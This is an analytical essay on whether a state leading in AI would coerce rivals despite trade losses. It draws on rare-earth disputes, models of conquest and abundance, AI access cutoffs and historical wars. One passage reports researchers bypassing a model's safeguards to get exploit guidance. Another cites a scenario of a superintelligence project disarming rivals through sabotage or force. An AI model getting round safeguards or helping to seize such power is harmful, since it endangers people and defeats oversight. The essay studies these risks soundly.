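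China said the new rule broke an understanding between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Even so, on 24 November China extended the suspension of its mineral ban until 27 January 2027. The pause on its newer rare-earth controls, like the wider truce, runs only until 10 January.

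Washington has since announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced legged robots and their parts, which take effect on 29 December. Chinese companies made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Most buyers still use them for research, so the immediate loss to American industry would be small. The loss could grow much larger if AI made robots useful in factories, because the leader's software would then depend on machines that its rival makes.

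### Why a stronger leader might act differently

The contest suggests that a leader can be very sensitive to losing a small but essential import. The United States has a much larger economy than China and, by most accounts, better AI, but it retreated in a tariff war when China restricted a few materials. It may have delayed a chip restriction for the same reason. Estimates of total trade losses would not have predicted this, because the materials account for so little spending.

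But while the United States made concessions on tariffs, it kept the ban on its best chips and tightened its controls three days before a summit with Xi. American officials may have valued the AI lead more than they feared another shortage. They may also have expected China not to retaliate, since ending the truce would hurt China. Either way, dependence on Chinese minerals restrained them less on chips, where the lead was directly at stake.

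We can't infer from either result how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would act. In terms of the earlier inequality, the retreat on tariffs suggests only that N, the expected gain after every cost except trade, was no greater than T. The gain from a tariff war is modest. A state that could disarm its rivals might have an N many times larger, and it might be able to prevent retaliation or seize the materials it needed.

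The United States had no such option in 2025. Its AI had not yet made its economy much larger, and China could answer every restriction with one of its own. The truce ended the shortages before anyone could see how American industry would cope with several years of them.

Growing stronger might not make the leader less sensitive to a trade cutoff. If AI multiplied American output while motors and chip factories still needed the same Chinese materials, an embargo would halt far more production than it could in 2025. The leader would then have good reason to stockpile a few years' supply of magnets and gallium before threatening anyone, but seeing that stockpile grow would give a rival good reason to stop selling.

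## What would coercion add to what the leader could get by trading?

A state far ahead in AI could profit enormously by trading, without threatening anyone. G, the marginal gain from exploitation, is only what coercion would add to those profits, and for some aims that may be little.

### What the leader could get without force

The most obvious way for the leader to gain peacefully is to charge a high price for AI services. Davidson notes in his Forethought post that a single American company selling AI labour abroad could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade. If several companies competed, the foreign firms that supplied the factories and workers might keep most of the gains. In the earlier invented example, American profits were $1.5 trillion a year without serious competition and $0.4 trillion with it.

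The leader could also spend its profits on foreign assets. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion and asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of it, so that they owned both the AI and the machines it directs. At today's prices, profits of $1.5 trillion a year would buy less than half a percent of the stock each year. Profits of $15 trillion, the figure in the same example for AI that doubled foreign output, would buy nearly 4 percent. But the prices of good factories and mines would rise, and foreign governments might block the sales.

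A leader that needs a deal less than its partner does can usually get better terms, too. It might offer cheap AI in return for a military base, a mining concession or a promise to stay out of a rival's alliance.

It can be hard to say where this kind of bargaining ends and coercion begins. Offering AI to a new customer in exchange for a military base is trade, but if a country's hospitals and factories already run on American AI, and the US threatens to switch it off unless it gets the base, that is coercion. The leader gets the same base either way, so if it could have bought the base for $10 billion, the threat adds at most $10 billion to G, however valuable the base is.

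### Taking other countries' wealth

Suppose the leader produces 25 units a year and the rest of the world 75, roughly the shares of the United States and everyone else today. If the leader seizes a tenth of what the others produce, or 7.5 units, it becomes 30 percent richer. If the leader first grows to 900 units while the others don't grow, the same seizure makes it only 0.8 percent richer. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a published model.

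| Assumption | Leader | Rest of the world | Gain from seizing a tenth of the rest | Loss from ending all trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25 | 75 | 30% | 1.9% |
| Only the leader grows, and its imports stay the same size | 900 | 75 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| All countries grow equally | 900 | 2,700 | 30% | 1.9% |

The last column uses the standard formula for giving up all trade, with an elasticity of 5. In every row the seizure is worth about 16 times as much as the lost trade. That ratio depends on assuming that the leader can take a tenth of foreign output at no cost, but growth hardly changes it. If some other cost made the seizure not worthwhile when the leader produced 25, and that cost stayed in proportion to the seizure's value and the lost trade, the seizure would still not be worthwhile at 900.

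This is a serious problem for the claim when the gain comes from seizing other people's wealth. The claim holds only if the gain stays large while the trade loss becomes trivial, but growth that makes the trade loss small also makes the seizable wealth small. Trade could even become a stronger restraint. If the leader's imports grew with the size of both economies, as in the earlier table, the trade loss in the second row would be 0.19 percent, and the seizure would be worth only about four and a half times that loss.

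A leader 36 times its original size could probably take more than a tenth of the rest of the world's output. But even if it took all 75 units, it would become only 8.3 percent richer, and that assumes other countries would keep producing after losing everything they made.

### Does conquest pay?

Political scientists disagree about how much a conqueror can extract from a modern economy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued, against Angell, that ruthless conquerors can profit. He studied cases such as the German occupation of western Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Industrial societies produce far more than their people need to live, and Liberman found that the conqueror could often collect much of the surplus because most people cooperated once open resistance looked hopeless. Modern communications also helped the occupiers keep control.

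Stephen Brooks doubted that this still applied to the richest countries. In *Producing Security* (2005), he argued that multinational companies now spread production across many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of a supply chain. Companies could stop investing in the occupied country, and the repression needed to control it would discourage innovation. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) similarly argues that rich states have less reason to fight over territory, because knowledge and finance are hard to seize and soldiers are expensive. But he thinks rich states may still fight to change other governments' policies.

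Automation could weaken some of these arguments. Suppose a country produced 10 units a year before it was invaded. Resistance reduces this to 8, the population needs 4 to live, and a garrison costs 2, which leaves 2 for the conqueror. If the conqueror could have earned 1.5 from peaceful trade, G is only 0.5. Now suppose robots keep output at 10 whether or not the population cooperates, and automated surveillance cuts the cost of the garrison to 0.5. The conqueror then gets 5.5, and G rises to 4. A conqueror that no longer needed workers would also have less economic reason to keep them alive.

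These figures are invented. Automation would also make conquest less attractive in some ways. If the leader's robots can run a foreign factory, they can probably build a similar one at home. If physical capital doubled in a year, as Davidson first estimated, a leader that captured foreign machinery equal to a tenth of its own would save only about seven weeks of construction. The people it conquered might also use AI to sabotage the factories.

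Conquest would therefore be most worthwhile for getting things the leader couldn't soon make for itself, such as mineral deposits. Brooks's argument is strongest for a company like ASML, whose value lies largely in the knowledge of its staff and suppliers. Capturing its buildings wouldn't give the leader that knowledge, though AI might eventually help to reconstruct it.

### Would abundance make fighting pointless?

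In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that rapid growth would make seizing wealth a bad idea even for a leader that had not outgrown everyone else. If AI let everyone become vastly richer, a larger share would add little to what a fair share already provided, and trying to take it would provoke opposition that put the whole gain at risk. Drexler concluded that this risk would outweigh the gains from trying to grab everything.

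Drexler's 2024 article of the same title compares a 50 percent increase in the world's resources with a thousandfold one. It assumes that people value proportional gains, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The value of an amount is then its logarithm.

Suppose that two countries each have half the world's resources. The leader can accept half of the enlarged total or try to take 90 percent. If it fails, it keeps what it has today and gets none of the increase. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, p, is greater than

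(value of half the new total − value of today's holdings) / (value of 90 percent − value of today's holdings).

If the total grows by 50 percent, sharing it equally would give the leader 1.5 times what it has now, and winning 90 percent of it in a fight would give the leader 2.7 times as much. The leader should fight if its chance of winning is above ln(1.5)/ln(2.7), or 41 percent. If the total grows a thousandfold, that threshold rises to ln(1000)/ln(1800), or 92 percent. A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning should therefore fight in the first case and share in the second.

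The result depends on how much the leader would lose if it failed. If it would lose only a tenth of its fair share, it should try whenever its chance of success was above 15 percent, however large the increase. If it would lose only 2 percent, as it might from a break in trade, the threshold would be about 3 percent. Drexler's argument works because he assumes much worse failures, such as global destruction. The argument gives a leader good reason to fear nuclear retaliation, but it doesn't make an ordinary loss of trade a stronger deterrent.

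The result also depends on whether the leader faces one decision or many. Drexler stresses that the decision-maker must look ahead to the whole expansion. If output grew by half each year and officials considered only the next year, they would face the 41 percent threshold every year. People also differ in how they value very large amounts. A leader that valued the thousandth unit as much as the first would need only a 56 percent chance of success to justify trying for 90 percent of the thousandfold total.

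Drexler also acknowledges that some people care more about their rank than about how much they have, a problem he thinks abundance only partly reduces. He calls the value placed on power over others "problematic". A state may also fear what a rival could do with its new wealth. Drexler believes countries could build defences strong enough to make unequal wealth safe, but he leaves the demonstration to other work.

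### Gains that grow with the leader

A leader might want to make sure that no rival ever catches up with it. This security becomes more valuable as the leader grows richer, because it has more to protect. Suppose the leader believes there is a 5 percent chance that a future rival will use equally powerful AI to destroy or subjugate it. Removing that danger is worth about 5 percent of everything the leader will have. That comes to 1.25 units a year when the leader produces 25, and 45 when it produces 900, which is six times the 7.5 units from the seizure.

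The claim is much more convincing here than it is for plunder. If imports stay the same size, the cost of losing all trade falls from 1.9 to 0.05 percent as the leader grows, while the value of security stays at 5 percent. President Trump seems to see the contest in roughly these terms. In November 2026 he said "Whoever wins SI, wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. He used this slogan to argue for building data centres at home, but a government that believed it would put a very high value on staying ahead.

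Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a leader might gain permanent security. If automated research quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the project that built it might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and might use persuasion, sabotage or force to stop others from building superintelligence. The note calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the acceleration in AI progress is. Before the leader could disarm them, other countries might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless the leader shared its AI.

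G should include only the security that coercion adds beyond what the leader could achieve peacefully. The leader could spend more on defence, negotiate inspections of data centres, or outgrow its rivals. If these measures reduced the danger from 5 to 2 percent, coercion could remove only the remaining 2. A failed attempt to disarm a rival could also start the war that the leader hoped to prevent. The security argument for coercion is strongest for a leader that is confident of success but expects to be vulnerable later. Such a leader would have to be close to a decisive strategic advantage.

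Space could be worth far more than everything on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the planet, so Davidson suggests that a country able to harness the rest might increase output a billionfold if raw materials allowed it. Seizing the solar system would make even a very rich leader much richer, and it wouldn't have to govern a hostile population, since nobody lives there.

However, the leader could get much of this prize without coercing anyone. Davidson's simplest assumption is that each country would take a share of space in proportion to its output. A leader with 90 percent of world output would then get 90 percent of the resources. He points out that this alone could make a temporary lead permanent, because poorer countries that later copied the leader's technology would find the resources already taken. Coercion could add only the remaining 10 percent, which would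 make the leader 11 percent richer. A leader with 60 percent of world output would become 67 percent richer by taking everything.

Davidson leaves open whether one country could take nearly everything in space by getting there first. Other countries would have a strong motive to prevent it, because they could foresee that the winner would dominate them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids states to claim territory in space, so a leader that tried would be breaking an established agreement.

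Drexler's reasoning also applies to space. A leader with 60 percent of world output might have to choose between keeping 60 percent of a billionfold increase and trying to take all of it, with failure leaving the leader only what it had on Earth. If it valued each doubling of its resources equally, it would need to be nearly 98 percent sure of success before it refused to share. If it valued each additional unit of resources equally, it would need to be only 60 percent sure. A government that wanted to fill the solar system with its own people or ideology might value resources in the second way, since it could always use more space.

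Political aims are harder to compare with lost trade. A government might want to change another country's constitution, annex territory it regards as its own or be seen to win. These aims don't become trivial when the leader gets richer, so the scale objection doesn't apply to them. The leader can't always buy them either, because some governments wouldn't give up their independence at any price. Such an aim enters the inequality as the share of consumption the leader would sacrifice for it. If a government would give up 3 percent of the country's consumption to control a neighbour, and peaceful bargaining could never achieve this, G is 3 percent. Economic models can't provide this number, and officials may not know it.

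### Threats that leave trade intact

All of this assumes that the leader would lose trade by coercing the other state. But if that state gives in to a threat, the leader loses no trade, so a much smaller gain can make coercion worthwhile.

Suppose a concession is worth 1 percent of the leader's consumption, and a rupture would lose it 2 percent. If refusal would certainly cause a rupture, and there were no other losses, the leader should make the threat whenever the chance of refusal was below one in three. At one in ten, its expected gain would be 0.9 percent and its expected loss 0.2 percent. An AI lead could therefore encourage coercion simply by making other states more likely to give in. The claim is mainly about enormous gains, but a leader might exploit its lead for a modest gain because it expected to lose no trade.

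The commitment problem arises here too, because a successful threat has to include a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people have no reason to comply if they expect to suffer the harm anyway. A country that gives up a base to keep its AI has to believe that the leader won't demand a port next year. Otherwise, it might refuse even a small demand.

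### Cutting off access to AI

A leader could threaten to deny other countries its AI systems. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argues that if American systems became the backbone of AI around the world, Washington would have "a lever to deny adversaries access", and presents this as one advantage of exporting American technology to poorer countries. Trade would then create the dependence that made later threats effective.

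The force of the threat depends on how much customers gain from AI after paying for it. In the invented example, AI raises output outside the United States by $7.7 trillion a year. If American firms keep $1.5 trillion of this, their customers keep $6.2 trillion, which is the most they should pay each year to preserve their access. The more the firms charge, the less the government can extract by threatening to cut customers off. If the firms already charged the full $7.7 trillion, customers would lose nothing by going without AI, and the threat would have no force. A government has most to gain from the threat if its own companies compete with each other, which keeps prices low, but have no serious foreign rivals.

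Substitutes weaken the threat. If another country's AI could raise customers' output by 8 percent, compared with 10 percent for American AI, losing American AI would cost them at most the 2 percent difference, or about $1.5 trillion a year. A sudden cutoff could hurt more at first, because companies would need time to change software they had built around a particular model.

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could impose such a cutoff. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable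 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the order as requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It later said Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same, though it had an interest in saying so.

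Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter to block the technique. Fable returned worldwide the next day. A group of American organisations had already regained Mythos after the government approved their access on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

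The US restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models denied access, but they don't seem to have been coercion of another state. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports conditions that applied only to Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on its future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. There is no sign that Washington asked any foreign government for a concession.

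Some European lawmakers nevertheless called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best AI is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. The episode supports their argument, but the order cut off American users along with foreign ones, so using it to put pressure on a single country would also have hurt users at home. A leader that wanted to apply such pressure regularly would need a reliable way to tell its customers apart.

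Washington has also restricted access for an ally's government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on one by Politico. The institute had often tested models before release. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. This, too, put the United States ahead of a partner without demanding anything from it.

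A draft letter from the State Department comes closer to coercion. It would tell 35 countries that they can't belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of AI, chips and minerals, and a rival framework. The letter doesn't name China, but it followed Kazakhstan's decision to join both the American group and a Chinese one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes its warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Washington would be demanding that countries stay out of China's group or be excluded from shared investments and joint projects. According to The Jerusalem Post, the draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send it or whether the text might change.

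Countries will probably take such a threat less seriously if Chinese AI is good enough. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models only have to be useful and available to attract users, even if American ones are better. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can switch off the copies people already have.

For some tasks the gap is still large. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, whose safeguards the testers had turned off. Losing American models would do little harm to a country that mainly wanted AI to write documents, but a country that needed the best available AI to defend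 its power grid might give up much more to keep them.

American policy could also push customers towards alternatives. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that China would otherwise take them. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) suggests that this could speed up the development of home-grown AI in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If it did, Washington would have less to threaten those countries with later.

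Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that substitutes will become less useful. He puts the lag between the best models and the followers at about four months and expects it to grow as developers restrict access and give others less to copy. Middle powers such as Germany or Japan could then become richer in absolute terms and still be unable to refuse American demands. He suggests that a dominant power might want their land, a military base or a natural resource. These might be worth little economically to a leader whose economy has grown ninefold, but it could demand them for political or military reasons, and it would lose no trade if the other country gave in.

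Leicht advises these countries to hold on to things the leader can't easily replace, such as chip-making equipment and advanced factories. They could also host data centres for American AI companies, which would then have a reason to lobby Washington against a cutoff. As a last resort, a group of allies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years.

That estimate suggests a limit on what the leader could extract by threat. If the allies could escape their dependence for $125 billion a year, then in the long run they shouldn't pay much more than that to keep American AI. The sum is less than half a percent of American GDP. In the short run the leader could demand more, because the project would take years and need American chips and coding tools, which Washington could also withhold. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because he expects treasuries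 to balk at the cost of a speculative venture that the United States might try to stop.

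## Have states given up trade for a larger strategic prize before?

States have often fought or coerced partners they depended on, but they have rarely given up secure and valuable trade to do so. In several famous cases, the trade had already stopped, or leaders expected to lose it whatever they did. Statistical studies, which cover many more disputes, suggest that trade promotes peace most between states of similar size. That is consistent with the claim that a state far ahead in AI would gain more from exploiting its lead than it would lose in trade, but no study includes a state that far ahead.

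### Does trade restrain the stronger side less?

Trade between a large economy and a small one matters much more to the small one. Trade worth $20 billion a year equals a fifth of the income of a country that produces $100 billion a year, but only a thousandth of the income of one that produces $20 trillion. The larger country should therefore find it easier to risk that trade.

The political scientist Håvard Hegre looked for this effect in several papers. One of them, *Trade, Size Asymmetry, and Militarized Conflict* (2001), combined a model of trade and conflict with data for 1950 to 1992. The data list each pair of states twice, to separate what A did to B from what B did to A. The model implied that trade does the most to reduce the incentive to fight when the two states are fairly equal in size, and the data largely supported the model's predictions.

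He also identified a flaw in the usual measure of dependence, which is trade as a share of GDP. In the gravity model, which Hegre (2009), in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?*, takes up again, trade between two countries rises with the product of their sizes and falls with the distance between them. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two countries' GDPs, and k depends on distance and other obstacles, then

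trade = k·Y₁·Y₂.

Dividing the two countries' trade by Y₁ gives country 1's dependence on country 2, k·Y₂. By this measure, a country seems to depend little on any small partner. The ratio therefore partly measures the balance of power, which affects conflict for reasons other than trade.

*Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (Hegre 2004) replaced the ratio with "trade efficiency", which reflects how much individual firms and people in the two countries trade with each other, regardless of the countries' sizes. In its model, trade again reduced the incentives for conflict, most clearly between states of similar size.

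This finding has two possible explanations. The stronger state may care too little about the trade to hold back, as the claim suggests. Or the weaker state may give in before a dispute begins, so there is no dispute for trade to prevent. In the second case, trade could be making coercion easier, as it does in Polachek and Xiang's model.

Another, simpler problem for researchers is that trade can look dangerous when power is the real cause of conflict. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argued that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to fight. These countries also trade more. Suppose powerful pairs of states have a 4 percent yearly risk of a dispute if they trade a lot and a 5 percent risk if they trade little, while for weak pairs the risks are 0.5 and 1 percent. Trade lowers the risk in both groups. But if nine-tenths of the heavy traders are powerful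 and only a tenth of the light traders are, heavy traders will have an average risk of 3.65 percent and light traders 1.4 percent.

Barbieri's finding that trade increases conflict may have arisen because her models lacked a separate measure of each state's power. When Xiang, Xu and Keteku (2007), in *Power*, added one to her 1996 models, the result reversed, and trade appeared to restrain conflict. This strengthens the general case for commercial peace, but it doesn't settle whether powerful states respond less to trade. Testing that would require letting the effect of trade vary with power, rather than holding power constant.

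### What if a state has many other partners?

A state that buys from many countries loses less when its trade with one of them ends. Suppose a tenth of a state's spending goes to a rival's products. With a trade elasticity of 5, losing them would reduce its consumption by about 2.1 percent. If it first opens its markets to other countries, and the rival's share falls to 7 percent, the loss would be 1.4 percent.

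*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) tested whether two countries' trade with each other, and with everyone else, affects conflict between them. The main analysis used about 224,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. In 1,223 of them, the pair had a militarised dispute, which could be anything from a mobilisation of troops to a full war. The analysis compared these disputes with both kinds of trade four years earlier, controlling for distance, alliances, democracy, past conflicts and several other influences.

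Countries that traded more with each other had fewer disputes, but countries that traded more with the rest of the world had more disputes. To estimate the size of these effects, Martin and colleagues calculated the risk of a dispute in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, then recalculated it with those countries' trade at its 1970 level.

| Trade of countries less than 1,000 km apart | Yearly risk of a dispute |
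|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

By this estimate, 30 years of globalisation raised the risk for nearby countries by about a fifth. Trade with the rest of the world had the larger effect, even though in the typical nearby pair it rose by 60 percent relative to GDP, while trade with each other rose by 154 percent.

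The evidence that trade between two countries has a calming effect on their relations is also statistically weaker. The effect loses significance in several alternative tests, though its estimated size stays about the same. Both effects are extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, so we can infer little from them about the United States and China.

The estimates also can't show whether the stronger side feels less restraint. Martin and colleagues averaged the two countries' dependence on each other, which hides whether one depended more than the other, and they recorded whether a dispute occurred but not who started it. They also left out threats that never led to a display of force. If a leading state got what it wanted from its partner with only a threat, they would have counted that year as peaceful.

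Their theory suggests that trade would restrain a leader most if its other trading partners sided with its victim, because it would then have much more to lose. Globalisation makes a war between two countries less costly because each can still trade with others. But if the whole world divides into two hostile coalitions, neither has anyone else to trade with, so more trade between them makes war less likely.

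### Peace also causes trade

Morrow's point that fear of conflict suppresses trade applies to all these results. Researchers who jointly estimated how trade and conflict affect each other have reached opposite conclusions, partly because some left out distance or adjusted too little for size.

Conflict reduces trade. Martin and colleagues used a standard trade model and found that imports from the opponent fell about 22 percent below their expected level during a dispute. When they measured trade relative to trade with the United States, the fall was more than 35 percent, and trade took about 17 years to return to normal. Trade with countries outside the dispute hardly changed. Most of these disputes were much smaller than a war, but the results suggest that a limited clash would reduce trade between the state leading in AI and its opponent for a long time, and have very little effect on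 the leading state's trade with others.

To separate cause from effect, Martin and colleagues used two influences on trade that should have nothing to do with relations between the two countries. One was the tariff preferences that Europe began giving developing countries in 1971. The other was the pair's remoteness from large foreign economies, which changes as other countries grow. Two remote countries have fewer alternative suppliers, so they rely more on each other. Using only the differences in trade explained by these influences, Martin and colleagues again found that trade between two countries reduced disputes between them and that trade with others increased those disputes.

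Without this method, following the same pairs of states over time showed no calming effect of trade. Martin and colleagues attribute this to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. But growth in nearby economies might also affect disputes directly, for example if two states face the same rising neighbour. And because governments might have granted tariff preferences to their friends, the test excluded every country that had granted them, including the United States. The best evidence that trade causes peace therefore doesn't cover the United States, the state most likely to lead in AI.

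### Britain and China, 1839–1842

In the 1830s, Britain was the world's industrial leader and depended on China for tea. British merchants paid for much of it by selling Indian opium on the Chinese coast. Taxes on tea brought the government several million pounds a year, somewhat under a tenth of its revenue. India was only beginning to export tea, and the first from Assam reached the London auctions in January 1839.

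That March, Lin Zexu, the official whom the Chinese emperor had sent to end the opium trade, confined the foreign merchants in Canton until they surrendered more than 20,000 chests of opium. Lin believed that foreigners couldn't do without Chinese tea and rhubarb, so he expected Britain to be cautious. He offered to let British captains continue legal trade if they signed a bond promising, on pain of death, never to carry opium. Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, refused to let them sign, though at least one captain did. By the end of the year, China had banned British trade.

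The British cabinet decided in October 1839 to send a fleet to China. Elliot had promised the merchants compensation for opium worth about £2 million, and ministers wanted China to pay. The merchants also wanted more ports and an end to the small guild of Chinese traders that controlled foreign commerce. Trade was central to the decision, but mainly as something to gain, because ministers expected force to restore it on better terms. In the meantime, American merchants kept carrying tea out of Canton.

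British steamships could enter rivers that were difficult for sailing ships, and Chinese forces could not counter their guns. In July 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut a main route for grain to Beijing. In the treaty signed the next month, China opened five ports, gave up Hong Kong and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

The First Opium War is the clearest case of a technological leader coercing a supplier of something it couldn't replace. India didn't overtake China as Britain's main source of tea until the late 1880s, so Britain still depended on Chinese tea when it attacked. Lin had the equivalent of a near-monopoly on rare earths, but this didn't deter Britain because the British navy could force China to resume sales.

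The First Opium War gives less support to the idea that a huge prize made the loss of trade trivial. Britain could have kept the legal trade by accepting the ban on opium, so its gains from using force were the opium profits, the indemnity and wider access to China. Exports of British manufactures then grew far less than merchants had hoped. Britain used force because it expected to win easily and keep trading.

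### The European powers in 1914

In 1914 Britain was Germany's largest export customer, and both countries relied on imported food and raw materials. German generals had considered the possible loss of trade mainly as a problem in planning the war. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff, argued in 1909 that long wars had become impossible because nations now depended on uninterrupted trade and industry, so Germany had to win quickly. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, was less sure that it could. He dropped a plan to march through the Netherlands because neutral Dutch ports would let Germany keep importing if Britain blockaded German ports.

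The German leadership mainly hoped to gain security. Russia was expanding its army and railways, and Moltke thought Germany's chances in a war would be worse by 1917. Fearon attributes this motive to declining states. Germany would lose trade whenever it fought, so that loss did little to change the argument for fighting sooner.

Trade also helped make Britain and Germany enemies, because protecting it became a reason to fight. *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke) notes that 74 percent of Germany's imported food and raw materials came by sea, where the British navy could stop them. From 1898 Germany built up its navy, aiming to match Britain's in the waters between them. Britain also depended on imports, so it outbuilt Germany and began to plan against it. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey warned in 1911 that if one power dominated the Continent, Britain would permanently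 lose control of the sea.

Grey also thought that staying out of the war would save little trade. Bankers in the City of London had pressed unsuccessfully for neutrality, but on 3 August 1914 Grey told the House of Commons that Britain would suffer terribly whether it fought or stood aside, because its customers would be at war. If he was right, Britain would have lost most of the trade it lost even if it had stayed neutral. T, the expected trade loss, should therefore include only the part that depends on the state's choice.

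Defenders of the theory that trade prevents war often reply that the First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not between the powers that traded most. Bonfatti and O'Rourke agree that trade dependence doesn't explain how the war began. But the much larger trade between Britain and Germany didn't keep it from spreading to them, even though Angell had told a wide readership four years earlier how much such a war would destroy.

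### Japan in 1941

Japan's industrial output grew by 6.7 percent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States, where the Depression had been severe. This growth made Japan more dependent on foreign materials. According to figures that Bonfatti and O'Rourke collected, Japan produced only 20 percent of its crude oil and 17 percent of its iron ore just before the war, and no nickel or bauxite. The United States had supplied two-thirds of its oil in 1936.

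A group of Japanese officers concluded that a country couldn't win a long war if it had to buy its materials abroad. Planners estimated that control of Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia would make Japan self-sufficient in every major strategic material except nickel. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937. The war in China used so much material that Japan had to import more from the West, and it made Western governments more hostile.

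The United States banned exports of scrap iron and aviation fuel to Japan in 1940 and stopped exporting oil to it in July 1941. President Roosevelt hadn't meant the oil ban to be complete, but the officials who carried it out made it so. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years. Its leaders knew that the American economy was far larger than theirs, but they could see their position getting worse every month, and they attacked in December. A state leading in AI would similarly see its computing power decline if it were cut off from new chips.

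Japanese leaders therefore gave up very little American trade by going to war, because Washington had already ended most of it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that trade-dependent states often come to fight in this way. In his account, the trade they expect to have in future restrains them. Suppose trade with a partner is worth 10 units a year. A state that expects ten more years of it would lose 100 units by fighting a war that ends the trade. A state that expects the partner to cut it off after one year would lose only 10, even though current trade is the same.

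Bonfatti and O'Rourke modeled a similar argument with a leader, a follower and a country rich in raw materials. The follower's industry is growing faster than the leader's, but its home supply of raw materials isn't keeping up. In each period, the leader and the follower build armies and then either divide something they both want or fight for all of it. They can't make binding promises about later periods.

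If war doesn't interrupt trade, the follower's chance of winning is

y_F/(y_L + y_F),

where y_F and y_L are the industrial capacities of the follower and the leader. The follower gets stronger as it catches up, so it is happy to wait. Only the leader might attack, for the reasons Fearon and Powell gave.

If the leader can blockade the follower, the follower has to build its wartime army from the raw materials it has at home, x_F. Its chance of winning becomes

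√[(x_F/W) · (y_F/y_L)],

where W is the value of the disputed prize after the destruction of war. A more valuable prize makes the leader build a bigger army, while the follower can't respond because it has run out of materials.

Suppose the follower's industry grows from half the leader's size to three-quarters. Without a blockade, the follower's chance of winning rises from 33 to 43 percent. But if the leader can impose a blockade, and the follower's home supply of materials halves relative to the prize, a starting chance of 30 percent falls to 26 percent, even though the follower has become richer.

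Such a follower may attack before its position gets worse, provided war wouldn't destroy too much of the prize. It may also attack because, each year it waits, a blockade would do more economic damage. Or it may first seize the country that supplies the materials, even if it knows this will bring the leader into the war. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Japan fits this sequence better than any other case they examined.

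Only two players in the model can decide on war, and both are rational. Bonfatti and O'Rourke point out that real leaders were also moved by honour, prejudice and overconfidence. Wars of this kind are too rare for a statistical test, so for evidence they chose three historical episodes that seemed relevant.

An AI leader could share Japan's problem if rivals control materials that it can't replace, even though Japan was the follower. In the earlier example with hard-to-replace imports, a tenfold increase in home capacity raised the share of output lost to a partial embargo from 8 to 33 percent. A government that expected this might conclude, as Japanese officers did, that it should take control of the supply while it still could. Growing dependence would then encourage the leader to exploit its lead, instead of deterring it.

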